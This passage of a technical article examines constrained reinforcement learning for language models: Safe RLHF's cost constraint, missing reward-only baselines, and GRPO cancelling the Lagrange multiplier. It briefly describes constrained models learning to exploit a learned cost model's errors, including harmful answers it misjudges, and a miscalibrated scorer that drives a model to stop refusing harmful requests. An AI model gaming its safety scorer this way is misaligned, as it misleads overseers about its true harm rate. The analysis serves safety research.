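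A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C learned from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The rankings teach C to give more harmful answers higher costs. The labels fix its zero point, since training pushes C above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The training problem is then:

maximise the average of R, subject to average C ≤ limit

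The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. PPO trained the model on reward and cost together, with a Lagrange multiplier on cost.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but that was too hard to enforce, so they constrained the average cost instead. Because cost can be negative, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the constraint.

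Training started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, and ran for three rounds. Before the second and third, researchers wrote new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B.

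### The missing reward-only model

Safe RLHF did not include a PPO model trained on the helpfulness reward alone. Its main reference was Alpaca-7B, which had not gone through RLHF. The drop from 53.08% to 2.45% therefore combines the effects of the constraint, the new data and three rounds of PPO, and does not show how much the constraint contributed.

Two of the comparisons come closer to a reward-only run. Dai and colleagues trained one PPO model on ordinary overall preferences, and it became much more helpful but improved less in harmlessness than Safe RLHF. Its reward still partly reflected harm, because annotators could consider harm when choosing the better answer.

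"Safe RLHF" also trained models on reward minus weighted cost, R − νC, with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. At ν = 0.01, the model was trained almost entirely on reward. In GPT-4's judgement, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. This supports adjusting the weight during training, but seven weights cover the range coarsely, and a weight between 2 and 5 might have done better.

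*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) does include a reward-only PPO model:

| Measure | Reward-only PPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | 76.5% |
| Helpfulness win rate against the starting model | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Average reward | 2.78 | 4.05 |
| Average cost | −0.57 | −2.97 |

PPO beat the starting model on harmlessness without any cost model. The paper's explanation is that helpful answers also tend to be harmless, whereas speed and safety usually conflict for robots. This may be true of many prompts, but it doesn't explain why PPO earned less reward than Safe RLHF. If both were trained on the reward the table reports, PPO is a weak reference here too. Its run shows that training for helpfulness also brings some safety, but not how much the constraint reduces helpfulness.

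### GRPO and the disappearing multiplier

Many language-model researchers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO's value network can be expensive to train when the policy is a large language model. GRPO drops it and samples several answers to each prompt. The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

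If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss.

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation can cancel the effect of the multiplier in Lagrangian methods. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 minus this probability, or 0.8 and 0.4. With a multiplier of 4, the penalty subtracts 4 times the harm probability, which changes the rewards to 0 and −2. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the penalty, so the multiplier doesn't change the update.

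Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by standardising reward and cost separately before weighting and combining them. They tested the method on a vision-language model with three billion parameters that plans routes for a car. It had to avoid collisions it would be to blame for, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction in 99% of cases. The overall driving score ranges from 0 to 1:

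| Method | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| PPO on the overall score | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Neither constrained method was best on both kinds of scene, and neither met all three 99% targets. A collision or another serious violation reduces the overall score to zero, so plain PPO and GRPO are not reward-only references here. Both ended with a lower overall score than the model they started from, although they were trained to raise it. Girgis and colleagues blame the zeros, which give the model little information about how to improve.

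On school math problems, where the constraints concerned correct answers and formatting instead of safety, constrained GRPO got 71% of answers right with the smallest model, compared with 60% for PPO-Lagrangian. With the largest model, both got about 89%.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used standard GRPO as the reference for a safety task. The policy was a vision-language model with two billion parameters, and the test was 1,037 requests designed to elicit harmful help. These are averages over three seeds:

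| Method | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limit | 8.9% |
| Constrained GRPO, original harm and refusal scores | 7.6% |
| Constrained GRPO, corrected scores | 4.8% |

The corrected version refused 4.0% of 100 harmless requests and standard GRPO refused 1.3%, a difference of about three requests. Standard GRPO's reward already penalised harmful answers, so the gap between 8.9% and 4.8% measures the benefit of adding a limit on top of an existing penalty. A model trained only to be helpful might have been much more harmful.

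Han's experiments also suggest that a well-chosen fixed weight can match a multiplier. In runs with a different scorer, 7.6% of answers were harmful with a multiplier and 8.1% with a fixed weight of 2, a difference well within chance. With a fixed weight of 1.42, the value the multiplier had settled at, 12.0% were harmful, no real improvement on having no limit.

### Has GRPO replaced PPO?

PPO is only partly the reference for language models, since GRPO is now a common choice for constrained training of vision-language models and agents. Besides the work of Girgis and colleagues and of Han, *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a Lagrangian version of GRPO to train robot control models. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses constrained GRPO for agents that make clinical decisions, but warns that this does not guarantee safety.

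Researchers still use PPO when they build on Safe RLHF. The reward-only comparison described above used PPO, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines PPO updates with the reward and cost models the Safe RLHF team released. Other methods use neither algorithm. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

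The shared-backbone argument for robots applies here too. A constrained GRPO model needs a GRPO model trained on helpfulness alone as its control. Neither Girgis and colleagues nor Han included one, so the reward-only run is still missing after the switch from PPO to GRPO.

### Why a learned cost weakens the comparison

A cost of 25 in Safety Gym means that the simulator recorded 25 unsafe steps, but a cost of −2.97 from a learned model is not a count of unsafe steps, and the model can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' final cost model correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. It agreed with people about which of two answers was more harmful 70% of the time, and the people themselves agreed on safety only 67% of the time.

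Suppose a classifier mislabels 14% of safe answers and 14% of unsafe ones. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would appear to give them 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 10% would appear to have a rate of 21%. The classifier still ranks the two models correctly, but the fivefold difference between them looks small.

Training can make the cost model's errors worse. A constrained model learns to produce answers that the cost model rates as safe, including harmful answers that the cost model misjudges. Reward-only PPO never trains against the cost model, so it isn't trained to exploit those errors. Scoring both models with that same cost model therefore tends to exaggerate the constrained model's advantage. Safe RLHF's 2.45% figure avoids this problem because it is based on human labels.

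Scoring errors can also make the constraint push too hard or have no effect. The scorer in Han's main experiment estimated that the model refused 18% of harmless requests, when the true rate was 2%. With that 16-point error, the estimate could meet the 10% refusal limit only if the true rate were an impossible −6%. The multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing anything, including harmful requests. Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled answers. When Han deliberately made a scorer underestimate harm instead, the multiplier fell to zero and the limit had no effect.

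An independent judge makes the comparison fairer but does not establish the true rate of harm. In one of Han's comparisons, a judge given only the text rated the answers to 12.2% of requests as harmful without a limit and 5.7% with one. With a judge that was also given the images, the rates were 21.0% and 11.8%. The limit reduced harm by roughly half under both judges, but the remaining harm was about twice as high under the second.
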